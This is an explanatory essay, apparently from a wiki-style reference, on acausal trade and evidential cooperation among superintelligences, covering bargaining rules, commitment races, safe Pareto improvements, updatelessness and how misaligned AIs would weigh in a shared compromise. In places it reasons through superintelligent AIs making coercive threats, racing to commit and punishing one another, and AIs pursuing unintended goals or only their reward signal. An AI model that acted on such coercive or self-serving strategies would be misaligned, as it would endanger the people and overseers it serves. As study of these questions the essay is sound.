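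The same reasoning supports a weight of 1.6 or 2.2. Treutlein proves a folk theorem that generalizes this to any number of agents who are uncertain about one another. Every outcome that is at least as good for all of them as the no-deal equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This includes inefficient outcomes, such as the combination of 1 for Alice and 3 for Bob, which leaves neither worse off than having no deal. Having no deal is also a dependency equilibrium if the agents regard their choices as independent.

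The number of partners affects which outcomes pass this test. Another of Treutlein's examples has two equally common types of agent. A selfish act gives 3 to every agent of the same type and nothing to the other type, while a cooperative act gives 2 to everyone. An agent with one partner expects 4.5 if both are selfish and 4 if both cooperate, so cooperation fails the test. With ten partners, the agent expects 18 if everyone is selfish and 22 if everyone cooperates.

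Rationality in this sense therefore doesn't determine which deal superintelligences should choose. It also depends on the assumption that they already share a belief about what each choice implies. Treutlein considers this assumption too restrictive unless something like mutual simulation produces the shared belief. Without a shared belief, Alice might take her use of 1.7 as evidence that Bob will also use 1.7, while Bob expects both of them to use 2.1.

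### Threats

The Nash solution also depends on what would happen without a deal. In ordinary bargaining, talks can break down, but distant superintelligences hold no talks, so it is unclear what a breakdown would mean. The natural assumption is that each agent would pursue its own goals, though an agent could get a better deal if the others expected it to do something worse for them.

Treutlein gives an example in which two players each get 3 without a deal and 4 if they cooperate. The second player can also take an action that lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. If this becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the first would have got if neither had considered a deal.

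This outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, because the first player may believe that refusing would be evidence that the second will carry out the threat. Some equilibria therefore leave agents worse off than if they had all ignored each other.

Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in evidential cooperation, where nobody issues any. He also thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not accept a threatened outcome as the disagreement point. He recommends work from 2022 by the forum contributor Diffractor on bargaining rules that resist threats. Any such rule needs a way to distinguish a threat from a refusal to trade. A thumbtack maximiser that says it will make no paperclips without a deal is refusing to trade, but it is making a threat if it says it will melt down paperclips it would otherwise have left alone. The difference depends on what it would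 have done anyway, and the agents may disagree about that.

### Races to commit

Agents may also try to improve their position by committing themselves before anyone else does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

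Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will give in to a credible commitment if resisting would leave it worse off, and will make its own commitments if it expects others to give in. It therefore has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little about the others. "Early" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. If Alice works out that Bob has irrevocably chosen a weight of 2.2, her best response is to accept it, even if he lives a billion years later. She would have done better to commit to 1.6 before thinking about him. Adopting updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once, so agents may also race to adopt it.

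In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands too much. One counts anything above the Nash solution as too much, and the other anything above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war. For Alice and Bob, the difference between these rules would waste only 0.002 units of utility, so nearly all the harm would come from the punishment. Superintelligences that can never meet can't fight a war, but each could still punish another by filling its own region with things the other hates.

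Kokotajlo presents these claims tentatively and is not certain that the problem is serious. Agents also have a reason to learn more before doing anything irreversible. But a superintelligence might commit itself before reflecting, even if it would have handled the problem well after long reflection.

One possible defence is for an agent to make a commitment before simulating other agents. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued for this in April 2025. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and weakened the claim, saying only that the method might stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding could also help, but agents that never meet would have nobody to enforce it.

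### Making conflict less costly

Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. An early version was the surrogate goal. Suppose a thumbtack maximiser threatens to destroy a million paperclips unless a paperclip maximiser hands over a star. The paperclip maximiser could arrange in advance to treat a threat to paint the paperclips green exactly like a threat to destroy them. The thumbtack maximiser can then threaten to paint them, and will get the star just as often as before. If the paperclip maximiser refuses, its paperclips are painted instead of destroyed. If painting also takes fewer resources than destroying, both sides are better off.

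According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Oesterheld later developed the more general theory of safe Pareto improvements.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, found efficient methods for determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some games, but proved that other cases are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that agents might never adopt these improvements, because AIs or their overseers could first make commitments that are incompatible with them. A companion guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), describes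 how to test AI models for signs of this problem.

DiGiovanni considers it a strength that safe Pareto improvements don't require agents to agree on what is fair and don't shift bargaining power. For the same reasons, they wouldn't lead superintelligences to a common set of weights. Alice and Bob could agree to make their conflicts harmless and still disagree about w.

### When a smaller group does better

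The Nash solution assumes that if one party refuses a deal, everyone returns to the disagreement point. Treutlein points out that superintelligences could instead form a smaller group and maximise a sum of only its members' utilities. A deal is stable against this if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. The set of these stable deals is called the core.

In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents each get 3 without a deal. The first two can help each other and the third efficiently, but the third can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The first two have a reason to break away, because they can get 5 each by dealing only with each other. That outcome, which leaves the third with 3, is in the core, meaning that no group can make all its members better off by breaking away from it.

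Oesterheld's view of evidential cooperation suggests a reason for the first two agents to stay. He argues that agents should help even those who can't help them in return, because if they exclude weaker agents, that is evidence that stronger agents elsewhere will exclude them. If an agent's counterparts occupied all three positions equally often, they would average 4.78 under the Nash solution and 4.33 if the first two always broke away. But the first two agents know they hold the strong positions, so they have this reason to stay only if their choice is evidence about what similar agents do when the first two are in the third agent's position.

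Larger groups can also make deals that smaller ones can't. Suppose agent A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. No two of them can make a mutually beneficial trade, but all three gain if each helps the next.

Treutlein proves that a stable deal always exists if values add up across regions and agents outside a breakaway group don't make threats. He assumes that if a group leaves, the others may form groups of their own and choose whatever efficient deals suit them, however little those deals benefit the group that left.

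The result changes if agents assume that each agent outside their group will pursue its own goals. In another example, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 without a deal. The third gets 15 because it benefits from what the first two do for their separate goals. If the first two pursued a shared goal instead, they would get 8 each and the third would get only 5. A deal that gives the three agents 6, 6 and 17 is better for everyone than no deal, but the first two would leave it to get 8 each. No possible deal gives them 8 each and the third at least 15, so the core is empty.

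A stable deal exists once the third agent recognises that it can't count on 15. The outcome 8, 8 and 5 is in the core, because the third agent can't improve on it by leaving. Alexander's claim that joining the pact is always better than staying out may therefore be true even for agents that would have preferred a universe without any pact. Treutlein takes the example as strong evidence against using "everyone serves their own goals" as the disagreement point. He suggests choosing a disagreement point that is in the core, which guarantees that the Nash solution is also stable.

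### One deal or several

Since a stable universal deal exists under these conditions, superintelligences with additive values need not split into blocs. But they would have to find the same deal independently, and they could disagree about the bargaining rule, the disagreement point and how to treat agents that contribute little. The rules in the table give Alice and Bob similar weights because the two are in fairly similar positions. When agents differ greatly in resources or numbers, the same rules can give very different results.

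Agents that cooperate mainly with a few others may still be part of one deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes overlapping clusters, in which agents with several different value systems work on a priority they share while other agents work on a different one. If everyone chose their priorities by the same general rule, this would be a division of labour within one deal. Agents would form separate blocs only if they gave different weights to the same values.

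Several blocs, perhaps with similar weights, therefore seem more likely than a single universal deal. A complete absence of deals seems less likely among agents that already treat one another's choices as linked, because many combinations of weights would leave them better off than acting alone. Threats and early commitments could still make some of them worse off. A universal deal would be more likely if superintelligences chose the weights as though they didn't know their own values, since they would then have no position of their own to favour.

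## Bargaining as if one did not yet know one's own values

An updateless agent might bargain as though it didn't know its own values, since these may be among the observations it sets aside when it chooses a policy. If all agents bargained this way, with the same information, they would all choose the same deal.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to become Alice or Bob, and wants whichever one it becomes to get as much utility as possible. It should maximise the sum of their utilities, giving Bob's a weight of 1. Alice then gets 14 and Bob gets 2, an average of 8, compared with 6.58 without a deal. But Bob does worse than he would on his own, so he would accept this deal only for the sake of Alice, whom he might have been.

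The earlier standpoint doesn't provide a common scale for Alice's and Bob's utilities. If we multiplied Bob's utilities by ten, then under the same calculation both would spend everything on Bob.

### Paying after the coin has landed

An agent that accepts such a loss reasons as a UDT agent does in the counterfactual mugging. The UDT agent hands over $5 after losing a coin toss because the same policy would have earned it $1,000,000 if the coin had landed the other way.

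Nesov introduced the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with a perfectly honest predictor called Omega, a payment of $100 and a prize of $10,000. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Nesov ruled out two easy reasons to pay by stipulating that the offer will never come again and that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so almost no other version of the agent collects the prize. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, while timeless decision theory's answer seems undefined.

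A comment on Nesov's post adds a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. For an agent that must choose its policy in advance, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. An updateless agent therefore needs a prior, the probabilities it starts from, before it can decide what to do.

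### From power to the moral law

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander argues that the reasoning behind the counterfactual mugging leads to nearly the same idea. In his example, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor person says that, before the decision, they had resolved to give charity if they became the rich one, provided the other would do the same. Someone who pays in the mugging might pay here too. Alexander admits that this ignores some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict the rich one's thoughts, and whether the poor person made the resolution before either knew who would be poor.

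He then applies the idea to the pact between superintelligences. The pact could weight its members' values by their power, as in the 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. But a strong superintelligence might treat its strength like the result of a coin toss and give weaker members more weight, to do better in the case where it is weak.

For example, suppose a fair coin toss gives 9 units of resource to a paperclip maximiser and 1 to a thumbtack maximiser, or the reverse. Each machine's utility is the square root of the total amount spent on its product. If each spends its resources on its own product, it gets a utility of either 3 or 1, an average of 2. If they divide the total equally between the two products, each gets about 2.24 whichever way the coin lands. Both would agree to this before the toss, even though the winner would end up with about 0.76 less utility than if it had kept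 its resources for its own product. If utility were equal to the amount spent, each would average 5 with or without the agreement, and neither would have a reason to make it.

Alexander suggests that equal weighting might also make the pact easier to calculate. With equal weights, its members would maximise the total utility of all entities willing to join. He identifies this with the moral law, at least as utilitarians understand it.

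But the pact would count only those willing to join, whereas utilitarians also count infants and animals, which can suffer but can't take part. Most utilitarians care about welfare, but the pact would count a machine's preference for paperclips even if the machine felt nothing.

Issawiki's commentary, also called *The Hour I First Believed*, objects that the total depends on who counts as an entity. If everyone counts, values gain influence when they lead their holders to multiply. A universe with a billion thumbtack maximisers would have a billion times the weight of one with a single paperclip maximiser, even if both universes had the same resources. Superintelligences could avoid this by counting one representative per universe, but then the two universes would have equal weight, and the total would no longer be the one Alexander equates with the moral law.

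A further problem with counting representatives is that some superintelligences may never have had a chance of being powerful, perhaps because their values are very complicated or require them to leave resources untouched. An agent has reason to protect them if it imagines not knowing which existing superintelligence it will be, but not if it imagines not knowing who will win the contest for power, since they could never win. Issawiki notes that people have drawn conflicting lessons from this kind of reasoning. Dai used it to conclude that one might care less about leaving most of the universe's resources unused, while the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky used it to give more weight to long-term concerns.

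### Insurance against never existing

In a 2017 post from his series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong considers an updateless agent that bargains from an even earlier standpoint, before it existed. The agents would honour an ideal agreement based on a universal prior, which assigns a probability to every possible set of values without using the fact that any particular agent exists. Armstrong thinks trade might then reduce to maximising a single utility function. Nobody at that stage has resources to bargain with or a position to defend, so the natural agreement is to maximise the sum of all possible utility functions, put on a common scale and weighted by their prior probabilities. Every agent that later came into existence would have this same objective, and would not need to know who else existed.

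This goes well beyond ordinary acausal trade. A paperclip maximiser would make thumbtacks even if it knew that nobody anywhere wanted them, because somebody might have wanted them.

If each machine is equally likely beforehand to be a paperclip maximiser or a thumbtack maximiser, and returns follow the square-root rule, an agreement to divide all resources equally raises each region's expected paperclip utility from 0.5 to 0.71. But a paperclip maximiser that already exists may take its own existence as evidence and conclude that 75 per cent of distant machines share its goal. It then expects 0.75 from each distant region without the agreement, so it would lose by keeping the agreement.

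Armstrong calls the agreement "non-existence insurance". It benefits an agent's values in worlds where the agent was never born, and in return the agent makes sacrifices in worlds where it was. He objects that no agent can take out this insurance in time. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors has a selfish reason to change its decision theory, because doing so will make it more money. An agent that first hears of the counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed in its favour has no such reason, because paying would only undo its luck. Agents can usually prepare for future tosses, but no agent can prepare before it exists. So if Omega tells an agent that it had an even chance of being born with radically different values, the agent gains nothing by serving those values.

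Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent could benefit from agreeing if it might be a simulation, run to negotiate for a real agent that does not exist yet. A large network of agents might enforce the agreement, which would give newcomers a reason to comply. If every possible world is real, the agents who "might have existed" do exist somewhere, so serving their values can be part of an ordinary acausal trade. Alexander's argument relies on a multiverse of this kind, so Armstrong's objection weakens it less. However, the traders would still know their own values and could bargain on that basis.

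A defender of UDT can reply that Armstrong is applying the wrong test. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this reply in general form in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He writes that an updateless mind denies that rational choice ever meant doing what is best in the one branch of reality where the agent finds itself. On this view, it doesn't matter that an existing agent gains nothing from the insurance.

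One variant of the mugging makes this attitude look attractive. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 every time, while one that always refuses gets nothing. But the agent that pays receives the prize in its own world, whereas non-existence insurance never benefits an agent's values in the world where the agent gives up resources for it.

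The disagreement affects which superintelligences are likely to exist. Alexander points out that someone designing an AI would probably want it to pay in the counterfactual mugging. But designers already know their own values when they begin, so it is also too late for them to take out non-existence insurance. They could build an AI that honours deals about future coin tosses without making it serve values they might have had. Armstrong concludes that neither humans nor the agents they create need to honour agreements made before they existed. An AI would probably honour such agreements only if its designers accepted updatelessness as a principle, rather than for what they could gain from it.

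### How much to forget

Even designers who accepted the principle would have to decide what the AI should pretend not to know. Dai raised this difficulty with a thought experiment in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi, finds that it is odd, and therefore gives a paperclip maximiser control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given a staple maximiser control of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

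The staple maximiser now asks for control. It argues that before they knew the digit, both would have agreed to exchange universes, because the exchange would have given each a 50% chance of 10²⁰ units of its product instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. But the digit could never have been even. If the paperclip maximiser should ignore this fact, Dai asks, should it also honour deals it would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2?

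One participant in the discussion argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep its universe, because both machines can calculate the digit and the loser has nothing to offer. Another replied that if the paperclip maximiser could rewrite itself before calculating the digit, it would choose to become an agent that gives the universe away. The first participant changed position more than once and no longer knew the right answer, and the second admitted to being similarly unsure.

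A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests that agents should use everything they can calculate, but choose their policy as if they had made no observations. The paperclip maximiser would then keep its universe. In Alexander's multiverse, a superintelligence could calculate which others exist and how powerful they are, and would ignore only which of them it is, so the pact would have a definite membership. Soto replies that calculation and observation may not separate cleanly. He also doubts that all agents would give up the advantages of being updateless about calculations, especially if they made commitments before their beliefs had converged.

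Lukas Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates the same problem with two brothers sharing a pizza. One is hungrier and enjoys pizza more. Before they knew which brother that would be, both would have done well to agree that he should get more than half. In evidential cooperation, an agent would likewise choose the weights from a "point of precommitment", using only what it knew then about whose values are easy to benefit. That point might be when the agent first understood decision theory well enough to see the advantage, or before it had worked out anything at all.

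Gloor says parts of his discussion are probably confused, and he doubts that humans could or should follow such a policy. He sees no true original position except in the extreme case of knowing nothing. Even people who have hardly thought about the matter have a rough idea whether their values would gain. If they commit because they expect to gain, their choice is poor evidence that people who expect to lose will commit too. Alice would gain 4 from a weight of 1 and Bob would lose 1.16, so Alice's willingness to accept that weight is weak evidence that Bob would accept it. Gloor does think it may be reasonable to promise to honour an earlier commitment if later reflection shows that making it would have been rational.

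### When updateless agents disagree

Even if all superintelligences agreed to ignore the same facts about themselves, and each was perfectly updateless by its own standards, they could still start from different priors. If returns grow with the square root of the resources used, an agent whose prior gives paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight would divide its resources equally between them, but one that gives paperclips a weight of 0.75 would use 90 per cent of its resources on paperclips.

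Soto argues that this dependence on priors leaves most bargaining problems in place. As in the game of Chicken, an agent that always adapts to others can be exploited, while one that never adapts risks a crash. An updateless agent has to decide from its prior how much its actions should depend on what it later learns. Agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies, just as they may have incompatible ideas of fairness. Soto thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences would converge on the same level of updatelessness and choose from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance.

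Yudkowsky objects to any suggestion that updateless agents would be afraid to learn. In his view, they respond to new information as their earlier selves would have wanted, so information doesn't harm them. Soto agrees that they can plan to use what they learn, but says that the plan still depends on the prior. In a related exchange, *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, he adds that every prior has to end somewhere, long before it contains enough information to justify any permanent commitment. The reply is that early commitments and stubborn priors are failures that updatelessness should prevent.

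Soto argues that superintelligences would not necessarily solve this problem just by being very capable. As a Go-playing machine improves, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Similarly, smarter agents would find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a larger share for themselves. They would converge only if their ability to coordinate grew much faster than their ability to exploit one another, which Soto considers a separate assumption that still needs an argument.

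## Whose values would be counted

The compromise utility function is a sum over the agents that take part, so it depends on who they are and what they want. A superintelligence would have to infer both without observing any of the other agents. Humans trying to predict what the sum would contain have evidence from only one inhabited planet.

### Who drops out

Oesterheld lists five conditions for taking part. An agent must care about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or state of mind. It must care about places where other cooperators may live. Others must be able to learn its values in enough detail and have the power to promote them. Cooperation must also leave everyone better off than if each agent pursued only its own goals.

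A person who wants fewer lies told anywhere meets the first condition, but a person whose only moral rule is that she herself must not lie does not. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, but 68.2 per cent would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Oesterheld takes this as a sign that most people care about consequences to some extent.

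Some agents meet the first condition, but others can do little or nothing to help them. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who are skilled decision theorists but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies need different laws of physics from ours, so nobody in a universe like this one could help them. He also imagines a civilisation that values only new mathematical knowledge and is better at finding it than anyone else. It would soon prove almost anything that outsiders could prove for it.

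CDT agents are also left out, since they have no reason to help agents they can't interact with. Oesterheld thinks a cooperator can safely exclude them, because she knows this rule will never exclude her. But the excluded agents may still benefit if participants care about them. Oesterheld, for example, cares about the welfare of young children, animals and philosophers who defend CDT.

An agent does not need good character for its values to be counted. In another of his examples, pure sadists who reason alike play a cooperation game in which the prizes are hours of torturing a slave. Their best policy is to cooperate, since this gives each of them more hours. The values of sadists who care about torture everywhere could therefore be included in the sum, and other agents' values would have to outweigh them.

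Agents can also be partly excluded, since agents have less reason to help each other when their choices are only weakly linked. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents' choices may be much more strongly linked to those of agents who share their values. An agent would then have little reason to count anyone else's values. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden is unsure, but feels that his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. On that basis, he should care at least 10 per cent as much about their values as about his own.

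### Which of their preferences count

Only a participant's preferences about faraway things matter to the deal, because a distant superintelligence can't affect what happens near the participant. Oesterheld calls these preferences "far values". They often differ from what people want for their own families. For example, someone may favour legalising cannabis but dislike it if their daughter smokes it regularly. Finnveden uses the similar term "universe-wide values" for those that would dominate an agent's decisions if it could have a large enough effect beyond its own region.

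Psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about distant things and pay more attention to their central features. Oesterheld suspects that other intelligent species do the same, because planning far ahead and planning the next meal are different tasks. If so, values about distant things, which depend less on local detail, should be easier to predict than everyday values.

A participant's stated values may also differ from those it would hold if it knew more. If a thirsty woman asks to drink from a glass without knowing that the water is poisoned, most people would refuse her for her own sake. Knowing how to correct moral views is harder. Oesterheld, who worries about the suffering of wild animals, could tell himself that environmentalists would agree with him if they thought about it more. But they could equally say that he would come to love wilderness if he spent more time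 in it. He proposes correcting each agent's values only in ways that agent would accept, though he admits that finding out what distant agents would accept seems very difficult.

### Estimating the values of evolved cooperators

Oesterheld suggests starting with human values and asking which of them natural selection and cultural change would produce elsewhere. For example, species that live in groups and remember past encounters may evolve a desire to punish cheats, while a solitary species would have little use for one. Values that arise from common conditions should be more widespread than those that depend on accidents of history. The risk is that one can invent an evolutionary story to make almost any human custom look universal.

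Surveys offer some evidence of how cooperators differ from the rest of their civilisation, though Oesterheld calls it very weak. In surveys of the LessWrong community, where taking one box in Newcomb's problem is about ten times as common as taking two, members are overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. Among philosophers, answers to Newcomb's problem are almost unrelated to other views, with no correlation much above 0.15. Oesterheld cautions that the first people to take up an idea are often unusual. Computer users in 1970, for example, had little in common with those who came later.

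He also cites work by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change. People reliably supported a policy if they thought it would make future citizens more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, wealth or technology mattered much less. If other species resemble humans in this, the shared objective might weigh the character of distant populations as well as their happiness. But Oesterheld treats the result as an illustration until others replicate it, and notes that people may have valued kindness only as a sign of general welfare.

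He is sure that extraterrestrials care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, and reasonably confident that many of them want to satisfy the preferences of some other agents. He thinks a compromise may shift weight toward widely shared concerns, such as welfare, justice and freedom, and away from loyalty to a particular nation or religion. One action can serve a concern that many agents share, but it will rarely serve many separate loyalties, and each loyalty may have as many opponents as supporters. He says the case is not entirely clear, since some agents may care only about their own group's traditions and would lose from this shift.

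One objection is that, with so much uncertainty, agents should just promote their own values. Oesterheld replies that they don't know how common their own values are either. If everyone on Earth wanted the same things, humans would have some reason to think their values were typical. But people disagree, so none of them can assume their own view is the common one.

The estimates must be more accurate if the values of evolved species form small, isolated clusters, because a guess that narrowly misses a cluster helps nobody. If the values fill a continuous region, a guess that misses one species will help another. Oesterheld expects values on any one planet to form clusters, such as the major religions, but thinks that a large enough multiverse would fill many of the gaps, for example with people whose Bible tells them to fast during Ramadan.

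Those who hold the most common values may still not control the most resources. In *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, Oesterheld considers what might stop civilisations from settling space and gives some speculative examples. If most civilisations destroy themselves in war, the survivors will tend to be peaceful. If most never want to leave home, the adventurous ones will have more influence. Asteroid impacts would not favour any particular values.

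*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* makes the related argument that values which encourage expansion should be over-represented among the civilisations that expand most. *The convergent path to the stars* adds that races in which the winner takes nearly everything may narrow the range of values among those who shape spacefaring civilisations. Such selection would make the participants easier to predict but less like an average evolved species.

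### When civilisations lose control of their AIs

The participants would mostly be machines, whose goals may differ from those of the species that built them. Oesterheld, in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, expects these goals to depend on what the makers wanted and what they were able to build. Since it seems hard to specify everything a species values, many AIs may have a simplified version of their makers' values, or a procedure for learning them that partly fails. Some may care only about their own reward signal, and these would not take part in the trade. Oesterheld says that AI safety research is too young to show how AIs' values will differ from those of evolved beings.

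A forum commenter concluded that if humans are very likely to lose control of their AI, and are typical of civilisations at this stage, most of the bargaining power in the multiverse may belong to goals that nobody intended. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden instead estimates that misaligned AIs (those with goals their makers did not want) control about as many civilisations as evolved values do.

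Another reply is that unintended goals would largely cancel out, while evolved values would cluster and so dominate the sum. But few of these goals are direct opposites. A desire for more paperclips is cancelled only by a desire for fewer, and it competes with a desire for more staples. The reply is stronger as a claim about dilution, because a goal with few supporters would get only a small share of each galaxy's resources.

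Suppose agents with evolved values control 10 per cent of all galaxies and share a single goal. Misaligned AIs control the other 90 per cent, divided equally among some number of unrelated goals. All participants accept these figures and maximise a sum in which each galaxy's owner counts equally. The table gives the share of every galaxy that would go to the evolved goal.

| Number of misaligned goals | Evolved share with square-root returns | Evolved share with logarithmic returns |
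|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 92.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 10% |

If utility grows with the square root of resources and there are a million misaligned goals, the evolved goal gets almost everything. The misaligned AIs would agree to this because a tiny share of every galaxy gives each of them about ten times as much utility as it would get alone. If utility grows logarithmically, each goal's share matches the proportion of galaxies its supporters control, so dividing the misaligned AIs into more groups doesn't change the evolved goal's share.

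The reply therefore assumes that returns diminish slowly enough, that evolved species want similar things, and that failures produce AIs with very different goals. The last assumption is doubtful, because civilisations that run into the same technical problems may make the same mistakes and end up with AIs with similar goals. If there are only ten kinds of failure, the evolved share falls to 11 per cent even with square-root returns.

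Many failures might also be near misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so an AI that had learned all of them except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. On that view, a near miss is worth almost nothing to the AI's makers. Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile, since a universe of repetitive happiness would still be far better than one full of suffering, though he says his own concern with suffering may influence this judgment. If he is right, AIs that narrowly missed their makers' goals would add some support to evolved values instead of competing with them.

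### One chance in a thousand

A sceptic raised a similar question in the 2012 LessWrong discussion, arguing that an AI has direct evidence of its own makers' values, while any particular alien goal is so improbable that it would hardly count. The contributor who had posted the original argument replied that a goal's weight depends on the expected amount of resources behind it. The earlier example, in which a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million adherents counts the same as a thousand certain ones, comes from this reply.

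The sceptic answered that both numbers were made up, and that you could just as easily imagine a goal with a 90% chance of existing and an absurdly large number of followers.

The answer depends heavily on such choices. Suppose an AI is certain that a million machines share its own goal, returns follow the square-root rule, and all machines count equally. A cluster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, and a million members if it does, has an expected size of 1,000 and should get about a millionth of the AI's galaxy. If the cluster would instead have a billion members, its expected size rises to a million and it should get half, even if the AI has observed nothing different.

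The sceptic asked whether an agent could work out the real figures by thinking alone, and whether the result would be specific enough to act on. Humans care a great deal about government, sex and the moral status of unborn children, but they disagree about all three. An alien AI could predict that such a species exists without knowing what to do for it.

A superintelligence might do better than guess by simulating evolution on many kinds of planets, but it would have to decide which planets to simulate and how much weight to give each. It also could not check its results against universes with other physical laws.

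### How typical human values might be

Finnveden has roughly estimated how much his values overlap with those of a random evolved civilisation, excluding civilisations with purely local values and those run by misaligned AIs. He gives a one in three chance that his values will turn out to be fairly simple, perhaps a concern for pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilisations would then share them. If his values turn out to be complex instead, he expects to care about benefits to other civilisations 10 per cent as much as benefits to his own. The weighted average is ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.1, or about 18 per cent. If misaligned AIs ran an equal number of civilisations and shared none of his values, the average would fall to 9 per cent.

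Finnveden calls the numbers he used "terrible". The overlap may also vary between values. He suggests that far more civilisations might share a human concern about suffering than a detailed human vision of a good future.

A commenter on *acausal normalcy* describes their own values as "one sample among countless samples", and concludes that these values should have very little influence on what they do. All humans share one evolutionary history, so eight billion people don't provide eight billion independent samples. How much someone can learn from a single sample depends on their prior beliefs.

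Suppose there are 100 possible value systems, and two AIs each start by assuming that any particular civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of holding each one. The first AI thinks values are probably spread widely. The second thinks evolution usually leads most civilisations to the same values, but does not know which. Each then learns the values of one civilisation, its own. Under a standard statistical model of these two assumptions, the first AI then expects about 2 per cent of other civilisations to share those values, and the second expects about 50 per cent. With square-root returns, participants who all reasoned like the first AI would keep only 4 per cent of their galaxies for their own goals. If they all reasoned like the second, they would keep about 99 per cent, as in the earlier example with 100 other types.

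## Whether the shared objective would be simple or complex

If values vary widely across the universe, the compromise utility function adds up a huge number of goals, many of them perhaps as complex as human morality. Yet Alexander needs only a few words to state his pact's objective, which is to maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join. The two descriptions are compatible because a goal can be simple in several senses.

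### Three meanings of "simple"

A goal can be simple in different senses. It may be short to specify, and the usual measure of this is description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal. It may take little computation to apply, so that an agent can quickly tell which action serves it best. Or it may produce a simple world, such as a galaxy that contains the same thing everywhere.

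A goal can be simple in one of these ways and complex in another. The rules of chess fit on a page, so "play the best opening move" is a short instruction, but nobody has enough computing power to prove which move is best. The goal of filling a galaxy with copies of one particular brain has a very long description, because it must include every detail of the brain. But a machine with that goal can easily decide what to build next, and its galaxy will look the same everywhere.

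### Why the sum can be shorter than its parts

A few lines of code can print every string of a million binary digits, but almost any one of those strings takes about a million digits to describe. The whole list is simpler than most of its members because describing one member requires specifying which one it is.

The compromise utility function could work the same way. One specification would be "the weighted values of everything that evolves under these laws". A program for it would simulate the laws of physics, find the agents that qualify, work out what each one wants, put the results on a common scale and add them. The program doesn't get longer if the universe contains more species. Human values alone might need a longer program, because it would also have to specify where to find the humans. Picking out one species among a billion billion takes about 60 extra bits.

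Some of these steps might need long instructions. Oesterheld points out that evolution produced different human preferences separately, as tools for survival, so they are unlikely to form a coherent whole. A procedure for turning them into one utility function would have to settle many conflicts, perhaps arbitrarily. But the program would contain this procedure only once, however many species it applied to.

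A short specification can still take an enormous amount of computation to carry out. In his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor instructs an ideal reasoner to form a weighted sum of all participants' utility functions, choose weights that give everyone the same expected gain, and maximise the result. He says this may look simple but "really isn't."

To choose the weights, the reasoner would have to rank the best actions for every value system in every kind of situation. A million value systems and a million kinds of situation would require a trillion rankings. The reasoner would then look for changes to these actions that benefit several value systems, and predict what imperfect participants would do if they followed a provisional weighted sum. If some value systems gained more than others, it would adjust the weights. It would then have to repeat its predictions, because new weights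 change what the participants do.

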